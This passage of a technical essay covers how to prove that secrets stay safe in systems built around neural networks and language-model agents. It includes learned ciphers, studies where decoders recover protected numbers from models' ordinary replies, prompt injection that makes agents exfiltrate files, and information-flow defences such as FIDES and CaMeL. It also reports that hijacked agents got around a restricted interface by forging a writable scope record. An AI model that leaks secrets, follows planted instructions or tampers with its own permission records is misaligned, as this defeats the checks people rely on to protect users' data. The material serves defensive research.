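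Six of the 20 training runs failed, either because Bob's error stayed above 0.05 bits or because Eve got fewer than 7.3 bits wrong. For each of the other 14, Abadi and Andersen froze Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch. The best new Eve in each run got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, with a mean of 6.1. All 14 ciphers therefore leaked information to a new Eve of the same design, even though they had resisted the Eve they trained with. Abadi and Andersen counted a run as successful if the best new Eve still got at least 6 bits wrong, a threshold they called somewhat arbitrary. Ten of the 20 runs met it.

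They did not present this as a proof. They wrote that their model of the attacker "avoids quantification", meaning that it does not consider every possible attacker, and "results in much weaker guarantees" than classical cryptography.

### From wrong guesses to leaked bits

Eve's error rate gives a lower bound on how much the ciphertext reveals. Suppose Eve guesses bit $i$ wrongly with probability $p_i$. Someone who knows Eve's guess has at most $H(p_i)$ bits of uncertainty left about that bit, where

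$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is the binary entropy. Because $H$ is concave, the uncertainty left about the whole message is at most 16 times $H$ of the average error rate. The message started with 16 bits of uncertainty, so for the leakiest of the 14 ciphers the ciphertext reveals at least

$$16\left(1-H\!\left(\tfrac{4.67}{16}\right)\right)\approx16\,(1-0.871)\approx2.1\text{ bits}.$$

At exactly 6 wrong bits the formula gives 0.73, so a cipher could leak at least that much per message and still count as a success.

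The test gives no upper bound on leakage, and a better Eve would not necessarily give one either. *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with a network so small that the learned cipher could be written out as a formula. In one 8-bit cipher that defeated its Eve, two of the ciphertext bits were $p_3\oplus k_0$ and $p_1\oplus k_0$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Applying $\oplus$ to these two bits cancels the key bit $k_0$ and leaves $p_1\oplus p_3$, so anyone who sees the ciphertext learns whether those two message bits are equal. Two other pairs of ciphertext bits share a key bit in the same way, so the cipher leaks exactly 3 bits of information about every 8-bit message.

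Yet no eavesdropper, however powerful, could beat chance on Eve's test, because each message bit taken by itself is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. An Eve that guesses using $p_1=p_3$ gets both bits right half the time and both wrong half the time, so it averages one wrong bit out of two, the same as blind guessing. Eve's errors therefore give a lower bound of 0 bits on the leak, which is actually 3 bits.

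Coutinho and colleagues fixed this by giving Eve two messages and a ciphertext of one of them, and having her identify which one Alice encrypted. Cryptographers use this test to define secrecy. The leaky cipher fails it because an attacker given one message with $p_1=p_3$ and one with $p_1\neq p_3$ can always tell which one was encrypted.

None of Coutinho and colleagues' 20 runs with 16-bit keys learned the one-time pad under the original test, but 19 of 20 did under the new one. The proof that these ciphers are secret comes from their formula, not from Eve's failure to break them. Coutinho and colleagues rounded the trained weights to whole numbers, read off the formula, and saw that it combined each message bit with its own key bit, which is the one-time pad if the key is random and never reused. They still advised against using neural networks for encryption in real systems, and left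 open whether a network could learn a secure cipher whose key is shorter than the message.

### Attackers who come later

The Eve that trains alongside Alice is at a disadvantage because Alice's cipher keeps changing in response to it. An attacker on a finished product has a fixed target and no time limit. The same problem affects attempts to train personal attributes out of a network. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a tweet classifier alongside an adversary, a second network trained to recover the author's race from the classifier's internal representation. By the end of training, the adversary was right 49% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A new network with the same architecture, trained afterwards on the same data, was right 56% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets from outside the original training set.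 Using larger adversaries or several at once reduced the leak but didn't eliminate it. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same kind of recovery from a different system.

Abadi and Andersen had similar trouble with public-key encryption, where Alice encrypts under a key that Eve also sees. In most runs, a new Eve could decrypt nearly as well as Bob. In one run, five new Eves failed to break the cipher, but after Alice and Bob trained further, Eve broke that one too. Abadi and Andersen suspected that training had happened to produce security by obscurity.

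In *Teaching a Neural Network to Encrypt*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2016) wrote that the project's algorithm "isn't any good" and called it a perfect example of the rule that "Anyone can design a cipher that they themselves cannot break." Training against Eve automates this mistake, since it searches for a cipher that one particular opponent can't break and stops when it finds one.

Neural ciphers have a poor record against human cryptanalysts. Coutinho and colleagues recount a 2002 scheme in which two networks agree on a key by learning from each other's outputs. Its designers showed that an attacker running an identical network would almost never arrive at the same key. Other researchers broke the scheme within the year, using three methods.

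*NeuraCrypt* (2021) proposed that hospitals pass medical images through a secret network with random weights and publish the output, so that others could train on it without seeing the originals. It reported tests against trained attackers, including networks two and three times as wide, and acknowledged that the scheme fails if an attacker has matching pairs of original and encoded images. Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, broke it without such pairs. In the designers' public challenge, they matched all 14,643 encoded X-rays to their originals in under six hours on one machine. They describe their attack as turning an initial advantage of 1% into a complete break, so a tester who measures a small advantage can't assume it will stay small.

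Even a cipher that hid every message from eavesdroppers could fail against other attackers. Abadi and Andersen aimed only for secrecy, and their eavesdropper, Eve, cannot alter messages. In *Towards Neural Network-based Communication System*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues designed attacks that replace a ciphertext so that the receiver misclassifies the decoded data. They point out that the usual integrity check doesn't work because it needs the exact message, and the receiver recovers only an approximation. One could compute a conventional authentication code on the ciphertext instead, but then the integrity would come from conventional cryptography.

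Designers still test learned ciphers much as Abadi and Andersen did in 2016. *Neural Networks Meet Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2024) tests its cipher against an Eve that trains twice on each batch while Alice and Bob train once. Abadi and Andersen used the same ratio, which makes Eve slightly stronger.

### Eight models that refused to tell

The most common attack test for language models is to ask for the secret. Fairoze and colleagues did this with eight commercial models in April 2026. Each model's context contained a secret number and an instruction never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. The researchers tried each of five direct requests with four different secrets. The requests ranged from a polite question to a demand that the model repeat its whole context. The models refused all 160 times.

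Then they asked for ordinary things, such as a list of random numbers, a recipe or a quiz, without mentioning the secret. For each model and each length of secret, they drew 1,000 random secrets and trained a decoder, a small language model that predicts the secret from the replies. They tested the decoder on secrets left out of its training.

With two-digit secrets, the decoders recovered every test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between 94.5% and 99.5% of the individual digits from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4. With four-digit secrets, they recovered the whole secret 82% of the time from Opus and 44% of the time from Gemini Pro. These are the best results over many kinds of request and several decoders, which favours the attacker somewhat, but picking the best results can't turn a chance rate of 0.01% into 82%. When Fairoze and colleagues shuffled the secrets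 in the training data, leaving the decoders nothing real to learn, the advantage fell to 0.02 or less.

The figure for Opus also depended on the attacker. It was 44% with fixed requests and rose to 82% when the attacker adapted its requests to earlier replies. With the same change, the figure for Gemini Pro fell from 44% to 23%.

A further test used 178 requests that real people had sent to chatbots, with a one-digit secret in the context. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. For GPT-5.4, a decoder that used only the length of the replies was right 41% of the time, while one that used a numerical summary of their meaning was right exactly 10% of the time. For Opus, the meaning-based decoder was right 62.5% of the time, and deleting every digit from the replies lowered this only to 61.3%. A tester who tried only the meaning-based decoder would have found a large leak in Opus and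 none in GPT-5.4.

Fairoze and colleagues call two models resistant, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. They report that no decoder beat chance on these models with secrets of four digits or more. (For two-digit secrets, the main text reports a small leak and an appendix reports none.) They infer that the replies carry no signal, because more training data didn't help the decoders. But that doesn't rule out a leak that another kind of decoder could read. Their figures for eight-digit secrets also put first-digit accuracy above 30% for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, so apparently for Grok 4.1 Fast too. "Resistant" is therefore best read as meaning that these decoders didn't beat chance when accuracy was averaged over all the digits.

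### Why keeping a secret can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the leak comes from suppression, where a model that has to protect a number avoids producing it even by coincidence. A long list of random two-digit numbers should include 47 now and then, so its absence is evidence that the secret is 47.

When the context held other numbers of the same length, the decoders recovered the protected number and did no better than chance on the rest. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But the correlation comes mostly from the gap between leaky and resistant models, and Opus leaked more than GPT-5.4 despite avoiding the secret slightly less.

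The decoder's accuracy also varied with the wording of the instruction. It got 64% of the digits right in Opus's two-digit secrets when the instruction was a long, formal confidentiality policy, and 5% when it was a one-line request to keep the number private. This doesn't show that the casual request is safer, because Fairoze and colleagues had trained that decoder on replies under a different instruction and didn't retrain it. The patterns it had learned may simply not have matched the new replies. Gemini Pro leaked heavily under every wording.

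The attack needs practice on the same model, a secret of known length, and an instruction that singles out a specific value to protect. The secrets in the number tests were uniformly random, which real PINs are not. The bank's PIN does have a known length, but it sits among other account details, which can make it harder to recover. When the researchers moved a two-digit secret from an explicit "secret code" line to a line in a cluttered file about the user, exact recovery fell from 38% to 3% for Opus and from 49% to 1%, the chance rate, for GPT-5.4. It stayed above 50% for Gemini Pro.

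Secrets other than numbers also leak. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from Opus's routine writing whether a given personal memory, such as a health condition, had been in the context. Its true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 0.319. For a language model judge that looked for the memory in the text, the difference was 0.058. The test covered only one user's profile.

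Holtzman (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five frontier models a secret word and asked them for a story. The word never appeared, but a guesser could often pick out the right story from its themes and setting, with up to 79% accuracy. Under a stronger instruction to hide the word, the models steered their stories so far from it that the guesser's accuracy fell below chance, and reversing its answers often gave the right one. Abadi and Andersen foresaw this problem with an Eve that is wrong about every bit. Holtzman found no leak in short jokes, because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the word was.

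### What 160 refusals support

The refusals do support a statistical claim. Let $p$ be the average probability, over the 160 combinations of model, request and secret, that the model discloses the secret. The probability of seeing no disclosures at all is then at most $(1-p)^{160}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/160}\approx0.0185,$$

so with 95% confidence the average disclosure rate is below about 1.9%. A handy approximation is $3/n$ for $n$ trials without a failure.

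The bound is an average over eight models. Each model received only 20 requests, and the same calculation for a single model gives a bound of about 14%. The bound does not extend to other wordings, because the researchers chose the five wordings by hand instead of sampling them from everything people might type. It also covers only disclosure in words. The decoders used a different kind of evidence from different replies, so their success is consistent with a disclosure rate of zero.

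More trials would tighten the bound, but slowly. To show that fewer than one conversation in a million discloses a PIN, the bank would need about three million test conversations without a failure. Cryptographers often aim to keep an attacker's chance of success around $2^{-128}$, and confirming that by testing would take about $10^{39}$ trials.

Attackers also send messages that ordinary customers would not. Suppose the assistant prints the PIN in response to one peculiar phrase that no ordinary customer would type. Three million realistic conversations would almost certainly miss it. The measured rate would be accurate for ordinary customers, but an attacker who found the phrase would succeed every time.

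Testing can bound every attacker's advantage when the attacker sees very little. For example, the bank could test the assistant whose only leak is a formal or informal greeting by collecting 10,000 greetings under one even PIN and 10,000 under one odd PIN, all in reply to the same message. If 60% of the first set and 40% of the second are formal, the true difference is within about 0.014 of 0.2, with 95% confidence. No attacker who sees one such greeting can then distinguish those two PINs with an advantage above about 0.214, because the greeting has only two possible values and the bank has measured how often each occurs. This method does not work for free text, because nearly all possible replies would be missing from any sample the bank could collect.

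## Proving the protocol while treating the network as hostile

A proof of secrecy can show that the programs around a neural network keep a secret safe whatever the network outputs, so it does not have to predict the output. Protocol designers already assume that dishonest participants may send anything. For example, Lowe's repair of the Needham–Schroeder protocol has to work whatever messages Charlie, the dishonest participant, sends.

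### Giving the network to the attacker

Treating the neural network as hostile takes two rules in a symbolic model. Everything the network receives joins the attacker's knowledge, and the network may output any term the attacker can build. ProVerif needs no new features for this. The modeller declares the channels into and out of the network public, so the attacker reads every context and writes every reply. The model needs no symbol for the network's function and no equations to describe it.

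The resulting proof covers every possible set of weights. A real network computes its output from its context, its weights and some random numbers. An attacker who knows the context and the weights could run the same computation, so the network's output gives the attacker no new ability. The argument also holds in the computational model, because an efficient attacker combined with a network is still an efficient attacker.

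The weights must not depend on the secret, a condition that is easy to miss. If developers trained the network on a file that contained a key, the modeller has to include that key in the attacker's initial knowledge.

In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker completely controls an agent's behaviour. They argue that if a defence works even then, evidence that the agent is hard to hijack adds nothing to it. Because the proof doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, the bank could switch to a new one without redoing the proof.

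### The bank's three secrets

Suppose only the bank's tool server and its payment server hold the API key $\kappa$. The network outputs a tool call $c$. The tool server sends $\mathrm{senc}(\langle\kappa,c\rangle,k)$ to the payment server, where $k$ is a key the two servers share, and receives $\mathrm{senc}(r,k)$. It decrypts this and passes the result $r$ to the network.

The attacker knows $c$, $r$, both ciphertexts and the whole context. But $\kappa$ occurs only inside a ciphertext under $k$, and neither server ever sends $k$, so no rule lets the attacker derive $\kappa$. The same check worked for Alice and Bob. The check is valid only if $r$ never contains $\kappa$. A debugging tool could violate this condition by returning a copy of the request it had sent.

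The proof also fails if the network can control where the tool server sends its requests. The attacker could make the network name the attacker's server, and the tool server would open an encrypted connection to it and send the key. As in Lowe's attack, an honest party encrypts the secret for the wrong recipient. The bank can prevent this by restricting the tool server to a fixed list of addresses.

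A key that stays secret can still be misused. The hostile network can request a payment to the attacker, and the tool server will add $\kappa$ to the request as usual. Ruling this out requires a separate proof of integrity.

Once the bank's software puts the PIN into the network's context, the attacker has it, so its secrecy can't be proved. The bank could have a separate program compare the typed digits with the stored PIN and pass only "correct" or "incorrect" to the network. The customer would have to type the PIN into a separate field, because anything typed into the chat also enters the context. A symbolic proof would still treat the PIN as a name that nobody can guess, so the bank would have to calculate separately the risk that an attacker guesses it in three tries.

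Alternatively, the bank could leave the PIN in the context and confine the network's outputs. The modeller then keeps the network's knowledge separate from the outside attacker's, and adds to the attacker's knowledge only what gets out. *Tyche* (2025) describes this arrangement for a language model on a rented cloud machine. An enclosing program decrypts the user's prompts, passes them to the untrusted software that runs the model, and encrypts the replies before they leave. The model's software has no other connection to the outside.

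This protects prompts from the cloud company, but it wouldn't protect the PIN, because the bank's replies go to the person in the conversation, who may be a thief. Even if the bank restricted the network to a few fixed replies, the network could leak the PIN a few bits at a time through its choice of reply.

This method cannot prove that the old customer messages stay secret, because fine-tuning has already made the weights depend on them. Protecting them requires a guarantee about the training.

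### Sealing a router in hardware

Many companies reach language models through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of several providers and handles the billing. An ordinary router decrypts each request and encrypts it again for the provider, so the router's operator can read any password in the request and alter the tool calls that come back. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) move the forwarding into an enclave, a region of a computer that the operating system can't read. Accounts and billing stay on the operator's ordinary machine, the host. A program on the client's side sends a request only after checking hardware-signed evidence that the enclave is running the approved code.

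Xie and colleagues treat the host as hostile and assume that the provider and the language model are honest. Their work therefore doesn't cover a model that leaks a secret or generates a malicious tool call, but it is an example of a complete analysis of this type.

In their ProVerif model, the attacker controls every channel and can read, inject, replay, drop and reorder messages. It can run client sessions of its own, choose among the permitted destinations, and supply the credentials that the enclave presents to providers. It can also obtain valid hardware evidence for any program except the approved one. Against this attacker, ProVerif proved five properties:

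- Release: the client sends a request only after checking genuine evidence for the approved code, and each check justifies only one release.
- Acceptance: the enclave accepts a protected request only if the client released it, and never accepts it twice.
- Destination: a provider receives a protected request only if the enclave found the provider's address in a list built into the approved code.
- Response: the client accepts a response only if a listed provider received that request and sent that response.
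- Secrecy: the attacker can't derive the request, and changing the request doesn't change what the attacker sees.

Xie and colleagues also checked that an honest session can run to completion. Without this check, a model in which nobody ever sends a request would satisfy all five properties. They then removed one protection at a time and ran the proofs again:

| Protection removed | Properties whose proofs failed |
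|---|---|
| The attacker can't get evidence for the approved code from the hardware at will | All five |
| The evidence includes the enclave's encryption key | All five |
| The evidence includes a fresh nonce from the client | Release, acceptance |
| The enclave looks up the destination in its own list | Acceptance, destination, response, secrecy |
| The client authenticates the provider's response | Response |
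| Messages to the host contain nothing from the request | Secrecy (equivalence only) |

If the evidence doesn't include the enclave's key, the attacker can pass on genuine evidence with a key of its own, and the client will encrypt the request for the attacker. Without the nonce, the attacker can reuse old evidence, but the key in it still belongs to a real enclave, so the request stays secret. In the last variant, the attacker still can't derive the request, so a test for derivability alone would pass, but ProVerif can no longer prove that the attacker can't tell two different requests apart.

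The ProVerif model leaves out message lengths, timing and traffic patterns. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that someone who records only the sizes and timing of encrypted packets can work out the length of each token in a streamed reply and reconstruct text from those lengths. The operator can do this more easily because it can collect known examples from its own accounts. Fairoze and colleagues found with GPT-5.4 that reply length can also reveal secrets in the context. The host could collect similar evidence, and the ProVerif proofs do not rule this out.

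Xie and colleagues also give a proof on paper in the computational model. It bounds the host's advantage by the sum of its advantages against the hardware and the encrypted channels. This proof accounts for lengths and timing only by restricting the claim to pairs of requests that match in both, as well as in token counts and several other visible quantities.

The paper proof also assumes that the relay code reveals nothing else to the host. Xie and colleagues support this assumption with tests and a code review and leave a machine-checked proof to future work. The code is 851 lines long, which makes review practical. When the researchers planted ten flaws in a small test version, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

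### The perfect sandbox assumption

Agents can install skills, which are third-party packages of instructions and code that add abilities such as searching the web. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts the Dolev–Yao attacker to the distribution of these packages. The attacker can intercept, inject, modify and drop packages, publish them with false descriptions, and alter the registries that distribute them, but can't forge signatures.

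Symbolic proofs about protocols assume perfect cryptography, meaning nobody can decrypt a ciphertext without its key. Bhardwaj instead assumes a perfect sandbox, in which a skill can't reach any file, network connection or other resource without being granted a capability (an explicit permission) for it.

Computational soundness theorems connect perfect cryptography to hardness assumptions that many people have tried to refute. A sandbox, however, is ordinary software, and one programming mistake may be enough to let the network escape. Assuming that the network cannot escape is still useful because it concentrates the risk in one component, which engineers can test or verify separately.

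Bhardwaj gives a pen-and-paper proof that the attacker is maximal, meaning it can reproduce the effects of any other symbolic attacker. The proof matches each action another attacker could take with one of the six listed operations, so it doesn't cover an attacker who does something else, such as measuring how long a skill takes to run.

A second theorem covers a program that analyses skills before they run. If the program reports no violation, the skill never uses more access than it declares. The program infers access from patterns such as web addresses, shell commands and words for file operations, and Bhardwaj limits the guarantee to the behaviours that these patterns model. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, the program raised no false alarms, but its reported scores imply that it missed 20 malicious skills. An additional information-flow check caught nothing that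 simple pattern matching had missed.

### Proofs, searches and taxonomies

Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to find and call tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to hand tasks to other agents. *Systematization of Knowledge* (December 2025) described formal verification of MCP systems as a largely open problem. Researchers have since published many formal analyses of agent protocols, but only some contain proofs.

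The strongest results are machine-checked proofs that hold for any number of sessions. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used Tamarin to analyze four protocols through which agents buy things. They assumed the agent was untrusted and might pick the wrong service, change the amounts or repeat a request. They checked, for example, whether a seller can deliver a service without having been paid for that same service. Of their 86 cases, 46 reproduced known or calibration results and 40 revealed new inconsistencies. For each violation they kept, they added the smallest missing check they could find and proved that the repaired version had the intended property.

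*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also uses Tamarin, with the agent as the Dolev–Yao attacker. It proves an authorisation property, not a secrecy property: the system carries out an action only if a human approved it beforehand. The proof assumes that the person decides from the trusted details on the screen, not from the agent's explanation. Without this assumption, Tamarin finds a counterexample. It finds others if the website can show one action and have the person sign another, or if the agent can register its own signing device before the user does.

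Model checkers provide a more limited guarantee because they examine every state of only a finite version of a protocol. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the model checker TLC on five protocols, including MCP and A2A. They found 35 problems in the specifications and 30 more that appeared only when protocols were combined. In one attack they describe, two MCP servers both work as designed, but an agent fetches a web page through the first, follows an instruction hidden in the page to read a private file through the second, and sends the file out through the first.

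In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) explain that they chose TLC over ProVerif and Tamarin because its counterexamples convert directly into tests of real software. This makes TLC good for finding flaws, but if it finds none, that result applies only to the sizes it examined.

A machine-checked result also isn't necessarily about security. *μACP* (2026) combines TLC with proofs in Coq, a proof assistant, to verify resource limits and agreement between agents, but it leaves out the contents of messages.

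*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to help turn the A2A specification into a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searches the state machine for attacks. It found 11 vulnerabilities, including one that lets a client insert tasks into another client's conversation. Experts who reviewed the tool's reports rejected about a quarter of them. This method can find flaws, but it doesn't prove that the rest of the protocol is safe.

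Other papers mainly classify threats. In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, Acharya and Gupta (2026) list 23 types of attack, define a mathematical model of MCP, and report that their proposed defences have a "theoretical coverage of 91%". This is the share of their own list that the design addresses, not how often an attack would fail. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of the agent they concern and how long an attack takes to unfold. Chu also proves by hand a theorem about which defences can detect which attacks, but doesn't verify a protocol.

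### Secrets that the network has to use

Treating the network as hostile may seem too pessimistic to be useful. The method assumes that every secret in the context will leak, and an assistant that never handles secrets couldn't do much for a bank's customers.

However, many tasks require the assistant to trigger the use of a secret without reading it. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) bases a protocol on this distinction. Suppose a customer wants to pay an £80 electricity bill. The assistant proposes the payment, and the customer's own device signs that exact payment together with a fresh random value. A separate program, the custodian, checks the signature, uses the secret and returns only the result.

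Yu and colleagues prove on paper, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a hijacked agent can't obtain the key or a reusable substitute for it, and can't trigger an operation that the customer didn't authorise. The protocol alone doesn't protect the key from an attacker who can read the custodian's memory while it works; that protection requires special hardware. It also doesn't protect a customer who approves a fraudulent payment because the agent described it misleadingly.

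Baig and colleagues apply the same idea to data about hotels. In the usual design, the agent names a hotel in its request, and the server checks whether the agent's credential covers that hotel. A credential may cover many hotels, so a hijacked agent can name one unrelated to its task and pass the check. In their experiments, the server fulfilled all 26 such requests. They then removed the hotel's name from the tool's inputs and had the server take the permitted scope from a signed credential instead.

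That closed the original route, but in 12 of 56 trials the agents got around the new interface by forging the stored record of their scope, which the test setup had left writable. The security argument therefore holds only if the agent cannot change that record. Baig and colleagues state such assumptions and say that their argument is not a machine-checked proof. Their formal goal is also modest, since it still allows a hijacked agent to read data about every hotel its credential covers.

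Some tasks require the network to read the secret, such as summarising a confidential letter. A proof can still show that only certain people could learn its contents. If the network's only output goes to the customer who owns the letter, the network can't disclose it to anyone else, whatever it writes. If the network can also send e-mail to arbitrary addresses, the proof rightly fails, because a planted instruction could make the network send the letter to a stranger.

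The failed proof doesn't show that any particular model would obey such an instruction, because the method gives the same result for a model that resists every known attack as for one that leaks constantly. To let the assistant both read the letter and send unrelated e-mail, the bank needs a more precise method, such as labels that record which outputs may depend on the letter.

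## Tracking secrets through programs that call a language model

With information-flow control, the bank's software attaches a label to every piece of data and checks the labels before sending anything out. The assistant can then read a confidential letter and still send unrelated e-mail. The bank no longer has to assume that everything the network reads will leak, but it must decide which label each of the network's replies should carry.

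### Labels, joins and checks

An order on the labels determines where data may go. The notation $\ell_1\sqsubseteq\ell_2$ means that data labelled $\ell_1$ may flow to a place labelled $\ell_2$. For secrecy, public $\sqsubseteq$ secret, so public data may go anywhere and secret data only to secret places. For integrity, trusted $\sqsubseteq$ untrusted, so a trusted account number may go into an untrusted document, but text from an untrusted document may not determine the account number for a payment.

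When a program combines two values with labels $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, the result gets the join of those labels, $\ell_1\sqcup\ell_2$, the lowest label that both may flow to. For example, text made from the secret PIN and an untrusted web page is both secret and untrusted. A set of labels with such an order and joins is called a lattice here.

Labels can also be sets of people. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a lattice where each document's label is the set of people who may read it. The join of two labels is their intersection, so if the customer and a debt adviser may read one document, and the customer and a branch manager may read another, only the customer may read a summary of both. For integrity, the label is the set of people who may have written the data, and the join is the union.

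The software checks labels just before each tool call. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses variants of two rules. The first requires a trusted label for any consequential action, such as a payment. The second lets data go out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second rule alone would stop a planted instruction from making the assistant send a customer's statement to a stranger, but the instruction could still make it send the statement to the customer's adviser at the wrong moment.

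A program can also leak a secret through which branch it takes, and labels on data alone don't catch this. One example is the earlier planted instruction to send an e-mail reading "rich!" if the balance is above some threshold. The attacker wrote the word "rich!", so it carries no secret label. The secret affects only whether the e-mail goes out. The software therefore also keeps a label for the control flow, usually called the program-counter label. It is the join of the labels of all the conditions that led to the current step. Inside `if balance > threshold`, this label is secret. The software joins it to the label of anything the program sends, so the check refuses the e-mail.

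### Why a reply carries the label of its whole context

For ordinary code, a tracker can follow each operation and record which inputs it used. But a language model uses its whole context to compute the probability of every token, and nobody has a general way to prove that a given reply doesn't depend on a given sentence in that context. The number attacks by Fairoze and colleagues show that this dependence can be hidden, since a recipe or a list of random numbers can reveal a secret that doesn't appear in it.

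The safe rule gives each reply the join of the labels of everything in the context. FIDES and Garby and colleagues' LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, both follow this rule. If the reply is code, the calculus runs it with the conversation's label as the control-flow label, so nothing the code computes can have a lower label than the text that prompted it.

The rule is restrictive because labels only rise as a conversation grows. After the assistant reads a stranger's e-mail, every later reply is labeled untrusted and can't trigger a payment. Similarly, every reply is labeled secret once the PIN is in the context, even one that only says "Good morning".

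Costa and colleagues measured how labels and checks affect an agent's ability to complete tasks. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, where attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent reads. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks. Adding labels and checks, without otherwise changing the agent, reduced this to 37.5%.

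One way to get lower labels is to find the messages that influenced a reply, then generate the reply again from those messages alone. Costa and colleagues' framework allows this, though they don't use it. But the choice of which messages to keep may depend on the ones that were dropped, so it can also leak information.

### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed using two models. A planning model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never receives untrusted data. That data goes to a quarantined model, which can't call tools. The quarantined model's answers go into variables, which the planning model can refer to by name without receiving their contents.

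Suppose a customer asks the assistant to find Bob's address in a message and send him a reminder. The planner writes three steps: fetch the messages, have the quarantined model extract the address into a variable, and send the reminder to the address in that variable. An instruction hidden in a message can't add a step, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the correct plan will then send the reminder to the attacker.

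CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this by adding labels to the two-model design. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or blocks the call. The address in the example has an untrusted source, so a policy can block sending anything to it.

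CaMeL's designers did not prove that its interpreter tracks labels correctly, and they left formal verification to future work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that the choice of Python makes strong guarantees difficult, because Python programs can change their variables' types, jump to another part of the code when an error occurs, and inspect or modify themselves.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the plan runs. They translate the plan into a finite-state machine and use a model checker to test it against rules about whole executions, such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval" or "close every ticket that you open". CaMeL's own policies apply to one tool call at a time and can't naturally express a rule like the second one. If the plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns a path that violates it, and the planner tries to repair the plan. The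 translation lets every loop run any number of times, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan. The check also assumes the labels mean what they are supposed to mean, so it doesn't prove that CaMeL's interpreter tracks them correctly while the plan runs.

### What FIDES hides and what it proves

FIDES hides less from its planner than Willison's design does. When a tool returns data, FIDES moves a field into a variable only if showing the field would raise the label of the planner's context. In a list of e-mails, the planner might see the trusted dates but only placeholders for the untrusted subjects and bodies.

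This is enough for tasks where the steps don't depend on the content of the data, such as summarising three e-mails and sending the summary to a colleague. If the task is to create a calendar event only if an e-mail contains a meeting request, the planner's next step depends on whether one does. FIDES can query the quarantined model for an answer restricted to "true" or "false" and pass it to the planner. The answer is still untrusted, but FIDES also records its type, and a policy may accept a true-or-false value where it would refuse free text. An attacker who controls the e-mail then controls one bit of the planner's context, which is too little to hold a written instruction. Each further question adds another bit, so the policy also needs to limit the number of questions.

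Costa and colleagues claim a secrecy property for this kind of label tracking that is weaker than noninterference. They call it explicit secrecy, and they assume a model that always gives the same reply to the same context. Take one run of the agent and let $g$ be the function that describes how its tool calls changed the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that if two data stores $d_1$ and $d_2$ differ only in their secrets, then $g(d_1)$ and $g(d_2)$ look the same to the observer. Because $g$ comes from a single run, the definition does not cover what the observer learns from which tools the agent called. For example, an agent that e-mails the word "rich!" only when a secret balance is high satisfies explicit secrecy, because on the run that sends the e-mail, $g$ writes the same word whatever the balance is.

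Taken literally, the definition also misses direct copying. It treats the conversation as part of the path, so the arguments of a tool call are constants in $g$. If the agent reads the PIN 4821 into its context and e-mails it to a stranger, then $g$ is "put 4821 in the outbox", which produces the same outbox for every PIN. FIDES would block that e-mail because of its label, so it is stricter than the definition. Garby and colleagues similarly object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as in an agent that decides its next step by reading text.

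Costa and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker property because, they argue, full noninterference would effectively forbid any publicly visible action after any tool call that might have read a secret.

With its checks on, FIDES stopped every attack on AgentDojo that broke its policies. So did the ordinary agent with checks, while 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. The hidden variables recovered some of the lost usefulness, as the percentages of tasks completed with GPT-4o show:

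| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES beat the ordinary agent with checks by 8 percentage points on average, and by 16 when both used OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. It did worse on travel tasks, where many tools are harmless enough to use after reading untrusted data, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables.

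The perfect security score depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result therefore shows that the checks work when every dangerous field is labeled correctly, but a real bank would have to label its fields without knowing which ones future attacks will use.

### A leak through a branch that is not taken

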